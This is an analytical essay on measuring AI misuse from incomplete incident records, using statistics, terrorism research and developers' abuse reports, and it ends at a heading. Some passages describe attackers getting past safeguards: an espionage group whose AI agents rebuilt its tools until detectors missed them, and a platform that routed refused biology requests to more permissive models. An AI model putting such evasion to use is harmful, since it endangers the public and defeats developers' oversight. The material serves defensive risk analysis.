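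The OECD's entry on the Chinese operation shows how much a public database can depend on a developer. *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (OECD, 2026) adds a second item to the public record but is not based on a separate observation of the operation. It is dated to the day OpenAI published its findings, although some of the harassment took place in 2023. Its AI-generated summary also suggests that ChatGPT played a larger part in the harassment than OpenAI described.

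Researchers can correct some of these distortions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing the number of incidents by estimated use of the systems, adjusting for reporting delays, and using Google search trends to account for surges in public attention. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported incidents has fallen. These adjustments make trends easier to interpret, but they cannot reveal kinds of incidents that nobody has reported.

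### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

To estimate the size of a population they cannot fully observe, ecologists catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and check how many have tags. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that each register takes the place of a catch, and the chance of capture becomes the chance of detection.

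*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula for two lists. If list A has N_A cases, list B has N_B and N_AB cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

N = (N_A × N_B) / N_AB

Suppose an AI developer has found 400 scam operations and a messaging company has found 300, with 120 on both lists. The developer found 120 of the messaging company's 300 cases, or 40%, so it has probably found about 40% of all cases. If its 400 cases are 40% of the total, the estimated total is 1,000. This method doesn't require knowing beforehand what share of cases the developer detects.

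The formula is valid only under four conditions. Appearing on one list must not change a case's chance of appearing on the other. Researchers must be able to match cases between lists. All cases must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and none may enter or leave the population during the period studied. The French researchers could be sure of the last condition because they were counting deaths. They could hardly check the matching, because strict anonymity rules applied to one of their databases. AI companies would have a similar problem with users' private data, and scam operations also split up, merge and change their names.

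Independence is the condition that AI companies are most likely to violate. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate will be too low if a case on one list is more likely to appear on the other. Companies create this dependence when they pass each other leads. If tips raised the overlap in the example from 120 to 240 and the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 500. Two incident databases that draw on the same news stories are even less independent, and comparing them reveals little about incidents that journalists never heard of.

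*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, notes that researchers cannot directly test whether two lists are independent or whether every case is equally likely to appear. With a third list, they can examine the dependence between the other two, so the French review strongly recommends using at least three.

Unequal chances of detection can also make the estimate miss many cases. If the example also includes 1,000 careful operations, and each company has a 0.02 probability of detecting any one of them, the lists grow to about 420 and 320, but the overlap barely changes. The estimate rises only to about 1,120, while the true total is 2,000.

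Researchers can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each group of similar cases, as the French team did where its two lists differed. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines several reporting systems and estimates the number of incidents and deaths for each period or region. A similar study of AI misuse could estimate total harm as well as the number of cases, provided that each group had enough recorded cases. The group of five severe operations would have too few. If two companies each had a 0.02 probability of detecting any one of these operations, the expected number detected by both would be 0.002. When no case appears in both records, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

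## What an empty record says about rare catastrophes

A record with no catastrophes still limits how frequent they can be. If they happened every month, one would probably have turned up by now. The limit is tighter when the record is longer and the detection probability d is higher, but both are easy to overestimate.

### The rule of three

Suppose that catastrophes happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance that T years pass without one is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. This chance shrinks as r grows, and it reaches 5% when rT is about 3. The corresponding rate is

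r = 3/T

Statisticians call this formula the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate, meaning that if the rate were higher than the bound, a record with no catastrophes would occur less than one time in 20. Four years without a catastrophe give a bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year.

Doctors use a version that counts patients instead of years. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the upper bound on the risk is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The upper bound on its risk is 1.8%, which is 12 times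 the known risk of the old agent, so nobody could conclude from these figures alone that the new agent was as safe as the old one.

If the record captures only a share d of catastrophes, a true rate of r a year appears in it as dr, and the upper bound on r after T years with none recorded becomes 3/(dT). If d is 0.4, four years with an empty record are consistent with up to about 1.9 catastrophes a year. If d is 0.02, the figure invented earlier for a severe and well-hidden operation, the same record is consistent with up to 37.5 a year.

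The bound is a worst case, and the most plausible rate may be far below it. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 0.4/n as a best estimate after n trials without an event. If each day counts as a trial, four years without a catastrophe give an estimate of about 0.1 catastrophes a year, compared with 0.75 from the rule of three.

### How much of the past counts

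The rule of three gives equal weight to all four years, but AI models have changed too much in that time for this to be reasonable. Years in which no model could have given much help with a biological weapon show little about how often people will misuse a model that can. If only the models of the last three months are comparable to today's, T is a quarter of a year and the bound rises to 12 catastrophes a year. It rises only because the developer has stopped counting the 45 months that did not test the danger.

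Growth in use has a similar effect. Suppose that each use of a model carries the same small risk and that use doubles every year. If the first year had one unit of use, the first four years had 15 units in total, and the fifth will have 16. If no catastrophe occurred in those 15 units, the upper bound is 0.2 catastrophes per unit, or 3.2 expected catastrophes in the fifth year.

Delay also shortens the useful history. If an attack takes two years to prepare, nobody who started in the last two years has had time to finish. An attack prepared with AI could then have happened in only two of the four years without one, so the bound on new attempts doubles to 1.5 a year.

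If safeguards have instead improved faster than models' dangerous abilities, the earlier years were riskier, and the absence of catastrophes in them is more reassuring than the formula implies. An empty record can't show whether risk has risen or fallen, because it has no events whose timing could reveal a trend.

### When silence counts against a threat

Sometimes the question is simpler than a rate. A developer may want to know whether anyone is using its model to plan a mass attack. Suppose that, if such a threat exists, it would enter the record with probability d, and that no false record would arise if it didn't exist. Silence then has probability 1 − d if the threat is real and probability 1 if it is not. By Bayes's theorem, silence multiplies the odds that the threat exists by 1 − d. (The odds are the probability that it exists divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

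The effect depends enormously on d, as this table shows:

| Probability of the threat before looking | After silence, if d = 0.9 | After silence, if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 47% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The more likely a detector is to catch a problem, the more an empty record should lower the developer's estimate that the problem exists. Repeating the search helps only if each search has an independent chance of detecting the problem. With a detection probability d of 0.1, it would take 22 searches that find nothing to reduce the odds of a problem as much as one such search with d at 0.9.

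An attack that killed thousands of people would almost certainly reach the news, so its d is close to 1, and the absence of reports is excellent evidence that it hasn't happened. Preparation is much easier to miss, for the reasons already given. The d for someone who asks careful questions over several months might be 0.1 or lower. A developer that takes the absence of attacks as proof that nobody is preparing one is wrongly assuming that private preparation is as easy to detect as a public disaster.

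### Near misses that look like successes

People often make too much of a run of good luck. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew members. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

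The 24 earlier flights were too few to show whether the risk of losing a flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. All 24 had a 79% chance of returning safely at the higher risk and an almost 100% chance at the lower one. With no losses in 24 flights, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 1 in 8 on the risk per flight.

However, there had been warnings on several earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth that engineers believed would cause failure, and NASA took this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

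Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this habit experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third was saved from a problem only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

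In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a severe storm was likely. They knew that driving through it carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. About three quarters of those who had heard that the rover had survived earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who had heard nothing about earlier storms. Participants already knew the probability of failure, so they didn't need to infer the rover's sturdiness from the storms it had survived.

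In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley also found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how nearly the disaster had happened. An AI developer faces this choice when outsiders find a way around its safeguards before criminals use it. It can record that no harm occurred, or that the safeguard failed and the person who noticed happened to be friendly. After Amazon researchers found such a weakness in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic took the more useful approach and built a new classifier.

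### The anthropic shadow

A catastrophe that killed everyone could never appear in anyone's record, because nobody would be left to keep one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who ignore this will underestimate the risk of disasters that could cause human extinction. They used "anthropic shadow" to mean the possible past events that observers cannot see because those events would have prevented the observers from existing.

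Their simplest model has a single period in which a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happens with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Among histories with survivors, the share that include an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, survivors would find an eruption frequency of 1/11 in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we cannot use history to reliably estimate the chance of events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They thought the bias affected estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth.

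Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. The formula gives the frequency survivors should expect if they already know P, but they actually have to infer P from the frequency. When they do, their survival counts as evidence that eruptions are rare, which cancels the bias.

Suppose that life has survived 11 periods, with one eruption. Given survival, a single eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2 as if P is 1/11. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11, because life would survive 11 periods about 39% of the time, compared with about 0.14% if P were 1/2. Taken together, the evidence is about 72 times as likely if P is 1/11 as if it is 1/2, which is exactly the ratio for a coin that has landed heads once in 11 tosses.

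Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology and whose existence never depended on the eruptions. The Martian and the human have the same evidence about the eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. The human could not have observed a fatal eruption, but that doesn't change what the evidence implies.

Another way to reason about survival is the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were chosen at random from some class of observers. In a discussion of *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, commenters considered planets that go through a nuclear standoff. If the class includes everyone who lives before or after the standoff, finding oneself alive afterwards is evidence that such standoffs are fairly safe. If it includes only people who live afterwards, survival is no evidence about the danger, and the anthropic shadow can return. The commenters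 found this narrower class odd. Whether the shadow appears depends on the choice of class, which its original model did not specify.

The dispute affects actual estimates. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, tried to put an upper limit on the frequency of cosmic disasters without relying on our survival as evidence. It argued that if they were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that, at a constant rate of disasters, a planet's chance of surviving a given length of time does not depend on when it formed, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence of the rate. Thomas instead applies the rule of three to the 13.7 billion quiet years since the Big Bang and concludes that such disasters are at least 4.5 billion years apart on average.

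The anthropic shadow is irrelevant to most AI misuse, because even a terrible attack would leave plenty of people to record it. But one of Thomas's examples does apply. A woman fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide and catches only large fish. If she picked up the net by chance, her catch is no evidence about how many small fish the pond contains, but if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of its holes is evidence that there are no small ones. A developer's monitoring is more like the net picked up by chance, because the developer would probably have the same system whether or not hidden misuse was common.

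### What small attacks reveal about large ones

A record with no catastrophes may still contain many smaller events of the same kind. Terrorism is a useful comparison because researchers have counted deaths in thousands of attacks and found a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme attacks account for much of the death toll.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. The 9,101 deadly attacks killed an average of about four people each, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, or about 7% of all the deaths in the data.

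The researchers tested whether the larger attacks followed a power law, in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^(−α). Very large events are rare under a power law, but much less rare than people used to bell curves would expect. If Americans' heights followed a power law with roughly the same average as now, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The researchers estimated the size above which the law held, chose the α that made the data most probable, and checked how well the curve fitted. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, α was 2.38, which makes attacks that kill at least 1,000 people about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100.

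Models designed to explain ordinary attacks can fail to predict catastrophic ones. Clauset and colleagues took an existing model that predicted the number of attacks from countries' politics and economies, and fitted it to the number of deaths per attack instead. Its highest prediction for any attack was below ten deaths.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11 should have been. They removed that attack from a dataset of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, so the largest one left had killed about 500 people. They then drew a random sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats, fitted a curve to its tail, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. They repeated this 10,000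 times and averaged the results.

The estimated probability was 11% with a log-normal curve, 19% with a stretched exponential and 30% with a power law. When the researchers also re-estimated where the power law began in each sample, it rose to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. All of these estimates are far too high to call the attack a freak event. Data that ended in 1998 gave similar results, so analysts could have made much the same estimate before the attack.

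*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares learning from the record to seismology, where researchers use frequent small earthquakes to learn about rare large ones. By analogy, a developer with good data on minor attacks might be able to estimate the risk of a major one it had never seen, which is a serious argument for learning from the record.

The terrorism data are also evidence against the idea that records usually omit the worst cases. The database contained few domestic attacks before 1998, and Clauset and colleagues thought that large attacks were the least likely to be missing. As a result, large attacks looked more common in the earlier data than they were. For completed attacks, d can therefore rise with severity.

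The method works only if large and small events come from the same process and that process stays reasonably stable. Clauset and Woodard acknowledged that changes in technology and politics make this unlikely over long periods. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published comment on their paper, also questioned predictions of rare events based only on history. The number of attacks matters as much as the shape of the tail. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack that large at 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, and at 64–94% with 10,000.

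The data are thinnest for the kinds of attack that worry AI developers most. Clauset and colleagues had only 19 chemical or biological attacks with casualties, and the casualty figure they used for the largest, a nerve-gas attack in Tokyo, was too high. Their estimate of α for this group was 1.5, which implies the heaviest tail of any weapon they studied, but 19 cases are too few to establish that. Data on a thousand romance scams would not obviously help estimate how often someone will attempt a biological attack either, because the people, skills and motives are different.

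### Ranking by count and by loss

Ranking types of misuse by number of cases can give almost the opposite order from ranking them by expected loss (the yearly rate times the average loss per event). The figures below are invented, with losses in arbitrary units.

| Misuse | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Data theft and extortion | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
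| Mass-casualty attack | 0.02 | 500,000 | 10,000 |

Scams have the highest count but the lowest expected loss. The mass-casualty attack happens once every 50 years on average, so a four-year record has a 92% chance of containing none, even if d is 1.

The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* uses a hypothetical fire insurer to illustrate how incident-driven mitigation could go wrong. After every big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent fires of that sort. After a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but the rarest and largest have other causes, so most of the expected loss remains. The insurer may even be worse off, because it now sees fewer of the medium-sized fires that served as warnings.

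This argument depends on fires of different sizes having different causes, while the seismologists' method depends on earthquakes of different sizes having the same cause. If small and large events have the same cause, preventing the small ones should also reduce the large ones, and the record is a good guide. Extortion by lone criminals and by organised groups may be related closely enough for this to work, but the link between scams and mass-casualty attacks is much weaker.

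### Whether this arithmetic can justify any fear

Anyone can put a danger at the top of such a table by inventing a large enough loss. A disaster said to do a billion times as much harm as an extortion case will rank first even if its probability is tiny. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that accepting even a one-in-a-trillion risk of destroying the Earth would be far out of line with established policy on radiation. A developer that applied that standard to every disaster it could imagine could never release anything.

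Treating an upper bound as an estimate exaggerates the risk. If the developer put the 0.75 attacks a year from the rule of three into the table, the expected loss from mass-casualty attacks would rise from 10,000 to 375,000, without new evidence that such attacks were likely. Quigley and colleagues warn that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If three independent quantities each have a 5% chance of being as bad as their bounds, the chance that all three are that bad is only 1 in 8,000.

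Assuming the worst about a test's false-alarm rate can lead people to take a real alarm less seriously. Winkler and colleagues describe a baby, the daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound on the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using a best estimate that combined the record with experts' judgement. A developer that assumes the worst about false alarms could likewise underestimate the risk when it gets its first alert about a biological weapon.

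The size of the loss also has limits. An insurer cannot pay out more than its policies cover, as commenters on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* pointed out, and no attack can kill more people than it can reach. One commenter noted that a power law seen in small events need not hold for much larger ones. When Clauset and Woodard extended their curves from about 500 deaths to 2,749, the estimates differed by a factor of three. The gap would grow at larger sizes, because log-normal and stretched exponential curves eventually fall faster than any power law. An estimate of severity should therefore include how many people an attack could reach and what would stop it from spreading further.

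An empty record can also limit how likely a catastrophe is. If visible catastrophes happened once a year on average, four quiet years would have a probability of only about 2%, so four such years are evidence against that rate. Physicists had a much longer record when people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without disaster. Ćirković and colleagues describe this argument but reject its reassurance because of the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right, the Earth's survival is good evidence after all. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment, so they have to rely on threat models.

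A developer can also check how wrong its estimate would have to be to change its priorities. In the table, the mass-casualty attack stays first until its rate falls below 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years. It would therefore tie with extortion if its estimated rate were five times too high, and estimates for a kind of attack that has never happened could easily be that far out. The probability of four years without an attack is 92% at the estimated rate and 98% at the lower one, so an empty record barely helps the developer choose between them.

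## How attackers respond to what gets caught

The calculations so far treat misuse like fires or earthquakes, as something that happens at a fixed rate whatever the developer does, but attackers can change their behaviour in response to defences. This is called adversarial adaptation. For example, a person whose account has just stopped working can open another, change the request or go to a different company. A record of misuse can therefore become out of date as soon as a developer acts on it.

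### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose attackers can misuse a model by route A or route B. In the past, 90% of them took route A and succeeded 50% of the time, while 10% took route B and succeeded 40% of the time, so the average success rate was 49%. Nearly all the developer's cases involve route A, so it builds a safeguard that cuts the success rate there to 10%.

If attackers keep using the two routes in the same proportions, their average success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13. If they all switch to route B, the rate is 0.4, and the developer, who expected to prevent almost three quarters of successful attacks, prevents less than a fifth. If only half of the attackers on route A switch, the rate is about 0.27.

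Switching can even leave people worse off. If a successful attack by route B does twice as much harm as one by route A, the expected harm per attack rises from 0.53 to 0.8 when all attackers switch to B.

The developer's safeguard took 0.4 off the success chance of one route. Suppose the same effort could instead have taken 0.25 off route A and 0.15 off route B. Attackers would then succeed a quarter of the time on either route, so they would gain nothing by switching. A developer that assumed fixed shares would reject this plan, because it would expect a success rate of 0.25 rather than 0.13. It would choose the plan if it judged each option by the attackers' best reply. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), economists who model terrorism usually take this second approach, in which the government moves first and the terrorists then choose their attacks.

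The even split requires the developer to know about route B and roughly how well it works, but a record dominated by route A contains little evidence about either.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors, to estimate how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to terrorism, often by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the loss if it does. Ezell and colleagues defended this approach in 2010, arguing that estimating probabilities from current knowledge is not fundamentally different for terrorism than for natural hazards.

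In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that an attacker may use the risk assessment itself to choose an attack. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who knows the ranking would avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. Another attacker, with no idea what will work, might copy whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction would then come true, but so would a random one if the attacker relied on it in the same way.

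Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. Defending against only one plan cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, while defending against both cuts the toll to 200,000 for either plan. Plan B looks like the attacker's better choice, so the standard analysis recommends defending only against B.

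But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B then leaves an expected 180,000 deaths, while defending lightly against both leaves 144,000. If the attacker's research is too poor to change the choice of plan, defending only against B is still the better choice. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know.

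Brown and Cox also showed how a large and perfectly accurate record of past attacks can point the wrong way. The figures are invented:

| Attackers | Attack A: successes / attempts | Attack B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is more likely to succeed for both kinds of attacker, but attack A has the higher overall success rate because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only the bottom row, where attack A seems about four times as likely to succeed, will protect against attack A. If the new defence drives everyone to attack B and each group's success rate with it stays the same, the overall share of attacks that succeed rises from 29% to about 49%. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it knows how often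 each kind of misuse succeeded but not how skilled the people behind it were.

Ezell and Collins objected in a letter that intelligence analysts estimating the chance of an attack already consider what terrorists know. They added that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would scale to real terrorism. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim.

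The logic is right, but a counterexample shows only that the method can fail, not how often it does. In the table, for instance, elite attackers chose attack B only 11 times in 1,011. If they avoided it because it costs far more, they may not all switch to it. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who can't determine the attackers' probabilities list the plausible ones and choose the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. This guards against surprises, but the choice depends heavily on which probabilities the defender considers plausible.

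### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

The best-known evidence of attackers switching comes from aviation. American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973, after years of frequent hijackings. Later that year, Time's *American Notes* reported five months without a hijacking of a domestic airliner and treated the policy as a plain success.

Compulsory passenger screening did prevent hijackings. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, William Landes used data up to 1972 to forecast what would have happened without it, assuming that hijackers' chance of being caught stayed at its 1972 level. He forecast 41 to 67 additional hijackings between 1973 and 1976, when only 11 took place. He also found that the cost of screening appeared enormous.

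The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, as Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. They therefore expected groups to shift towards similar kinds of attack when one kind became harder to carry out. Enders and Sandler (1993) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988.

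They combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, which allows for links between types such as hijackings and kidnappings. Intervention analysis adds a variable that changes when a policy begins, to estimate the policy's effect on each type of attack. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which terrorists seize a building and hold hostages, increased. In the long run, fortifying American embassies reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations.

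Looking at one type of attack at a time can hide how attackers respond to what gets caught. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four policies against terrorism and judged metal detectors the most successful.

A later review combined five studies and found about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a US Justice Department summary. The combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are not five independent confirmations.

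Some evidence also suggests that attackers do not simply switch to another method when one is blocked. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely, but that the policies they studied reduced only hijackings unrelated to terrorism. Many of the people who stopped hijacking planes may therefore have had no political campaign to continue by other means. If terrorists did not hijack fewer planes, the growth in kidnappings needs another explanation. The studies used different data. Sandler, Arce and Enders (2008), in *The Challenge of Terrorism*, also acknowledged that nobody can observe how much terrorism there would have been without a policy.

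Both findings could apply to AI misuse. A person who tries a scam on a whim may give up after a ban, while a scam company with staff to pay has a strong incentive to find another way. If so, safeguards remove casual offenders first, and those who remain are on average more determined than the people the developer learned from.

### Two groups that adapted

Anthropic's 2026 abuse report describes a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Spies have traditionally used a set of hacking tools until defenders learned to recognise it, then had to spend time and money building another. GTG-20006 automated this work with AI agents that checked whether security products had detected its tools and, if so, rebuilt the tools until they went undetected.

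Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders. It said more cautiously that capable attackers can now "at least in theory" get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. A recorded description of a tool soon loses its value if the attacker can replace the tool automatically. The group's interests changed much less than its tools. It kept returning to Ukrainian officials and drone makers, so a defender could use knowledge of its targets for longer.

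The other case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Such work can also help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. But the research was to take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about it.

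The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform could send sensitive requests that Claude would refuse to another developer's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again under new identities, and it changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models.

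This last change most affects the record of observed misuse. Anthropic had discovered the platform because its classifier blocked a request. Once such requests go elsewhere, the classifier has nothing to block, and a developer that counted blocked requests would see an apparent improvement. Anthropic knew the research had continued only because people were still using Claude to edit the resulting documents.

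### What a falling count can mean

Suppose that 1,000 attacks a year take place on a developer's model and the detection probability d is 0.4, so 400 enter the record. The developer adds a safeguard, and the next year it records only 100. Attackers may have given up (deterrence), gone elsewhere (displacement) or become better at hiding (concealment). Each could produce exactly the same count:

| What happened | Attacks on this model | Attacks elsewhere | d | Cases recorded |
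|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 250 | 0 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Displacement | 250 | 750 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Concealment | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 |

Only deterrence has reduced the total number of attacks. All three may happen at once, and the number of detected attacks will also fall if the developer spends less time looking for them.

Evidence of harm from outside the company can help show whether attackers have given up, moved elsewhere or hidden their activity. If they have given up, victims should report fewer losses to banks and police. If reported losses stay level while the developer's count drops by three quarters, displacement or concealment is more likely. Counting attacks also doesn't fully measure harm. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported Sandler's conclusion that terrorists who switched from attacking buildings to attacking people may have caused more human suffering with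 fewer recorded incidents.

To look for displacement, the developer needs other companies' misuse counts, or counts of other kinds of misuse on its own model. A rise in either soon after the safeguard began would suggest displacement, especially if the same people or infrastructure were involved. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence against displacement, because some attackers will have moved to open-weight models, where no developer counts misuse.

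Concealment lowers d, which the developer can estimate from cases that outsiders report. If its systems had already flagged 40 of every 100 such cases before the safeguard but only 10 of every 100 afterwards, its detection has got worse. Staff can also stage misuse and see how much the monitoring catches, though this tests only the methods they think of. If the developer still has its old logs, it can search them with an improved classifier to look for misuse it missed.

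These comparisons need many cases, which seriously limits what they can show about the worst misuse, because it is rare. A developer that expects to record two severe cases a year will record none in about one year out of seven by chance alone.

### What adaptation costs the attacker

A safeguard may still be worth having even if attackers eventually get around it. In the example of the two routes, attackers who switched to route B succeeded less often than before. Attackers usually have a reason for preferring one method, so forcing them to use another tends to make their work slower, more expensive or less reliable. The table of elite and ordinary attackers shows that this isn't always true.

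The share of time an attacker loses to bans depends on how quickly the developer finds it again after it returns. If an operation needs three days to return after each ban and the developer takes 30 days to detect it, the operation loses three days in every 33, or about 9% of its time. If detection takes only three days, it loses half. An attacker that automates its recovery can keep working nearly all of the time unless the developer's detection speeds up too.

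Pushing users to a weaker model can also reduce harm. In another of the biology cases, Anthropic's safeguards confined a researcher to its weakest models, and the company estimated that they provided limited uplift. This benefit lasts only while the models still available are much less capable than those with strong safeguards. The chikungunya platform's operator could send requests to another company's model, so how well Anthropic's refusals protected the public depended partly on how that model responded.

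Attackers also give investigators more evidence when they adapt. The platform's operator had to create new accounts, and Anthropic inferred from documents people edited with them that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal, which clarified the earlier findings. GTG-20006 tried to escape one set of defenders by using Claude to rebuild its tools, which let another company see the operation.

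Both cases, though, involve attackers who kept using Claude. Attackers who switch to a model they run on their own computers leave no such traces.

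## What developers' abuse reports show

Developers' abuse reports describe many cases involving spies, weapons engineers and state surveillance. These cases seem to contradict the strong claim that real records tend to leave out the worst misuse, because if it were true, developers should seldom find operations that are both severe and well hidden. But developers choose which cases to publish, and they tend to choose serious ones.

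### What an abuse report can measure

An abuse report can describe in detail how an operation worked, and it is good evidence that this kind of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is. If a developer describes 10 espionage operations, it may have caught 10 out of 11 or 10 out of 1,000, and the report would look the same. To tell the difference, a reader would need the detection probability d, which nobody knows.

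The mix of published cases is no more reliable. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in about 20 months. For comparison, Anthropic bans millions of accounts a year, though for many different reasons. If most published cases involve governments, that may only reflect which cases investigators thought worth publishing.

The companies also have their own interests. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced a report on AI-run attacks and promoted a Google product that defends against them. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. Anthropic used its September 2026 report to accuse seven Chinese AI companies of covertly copying Claude's abilities, and to argue for the kind of data retention it had recently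 introduced. These interests don't make the cases false, and they could bias the reports in different directions, since a developer wants to show both that it catches criminals and that its models give them little help.

### A year of banned hacking accounts

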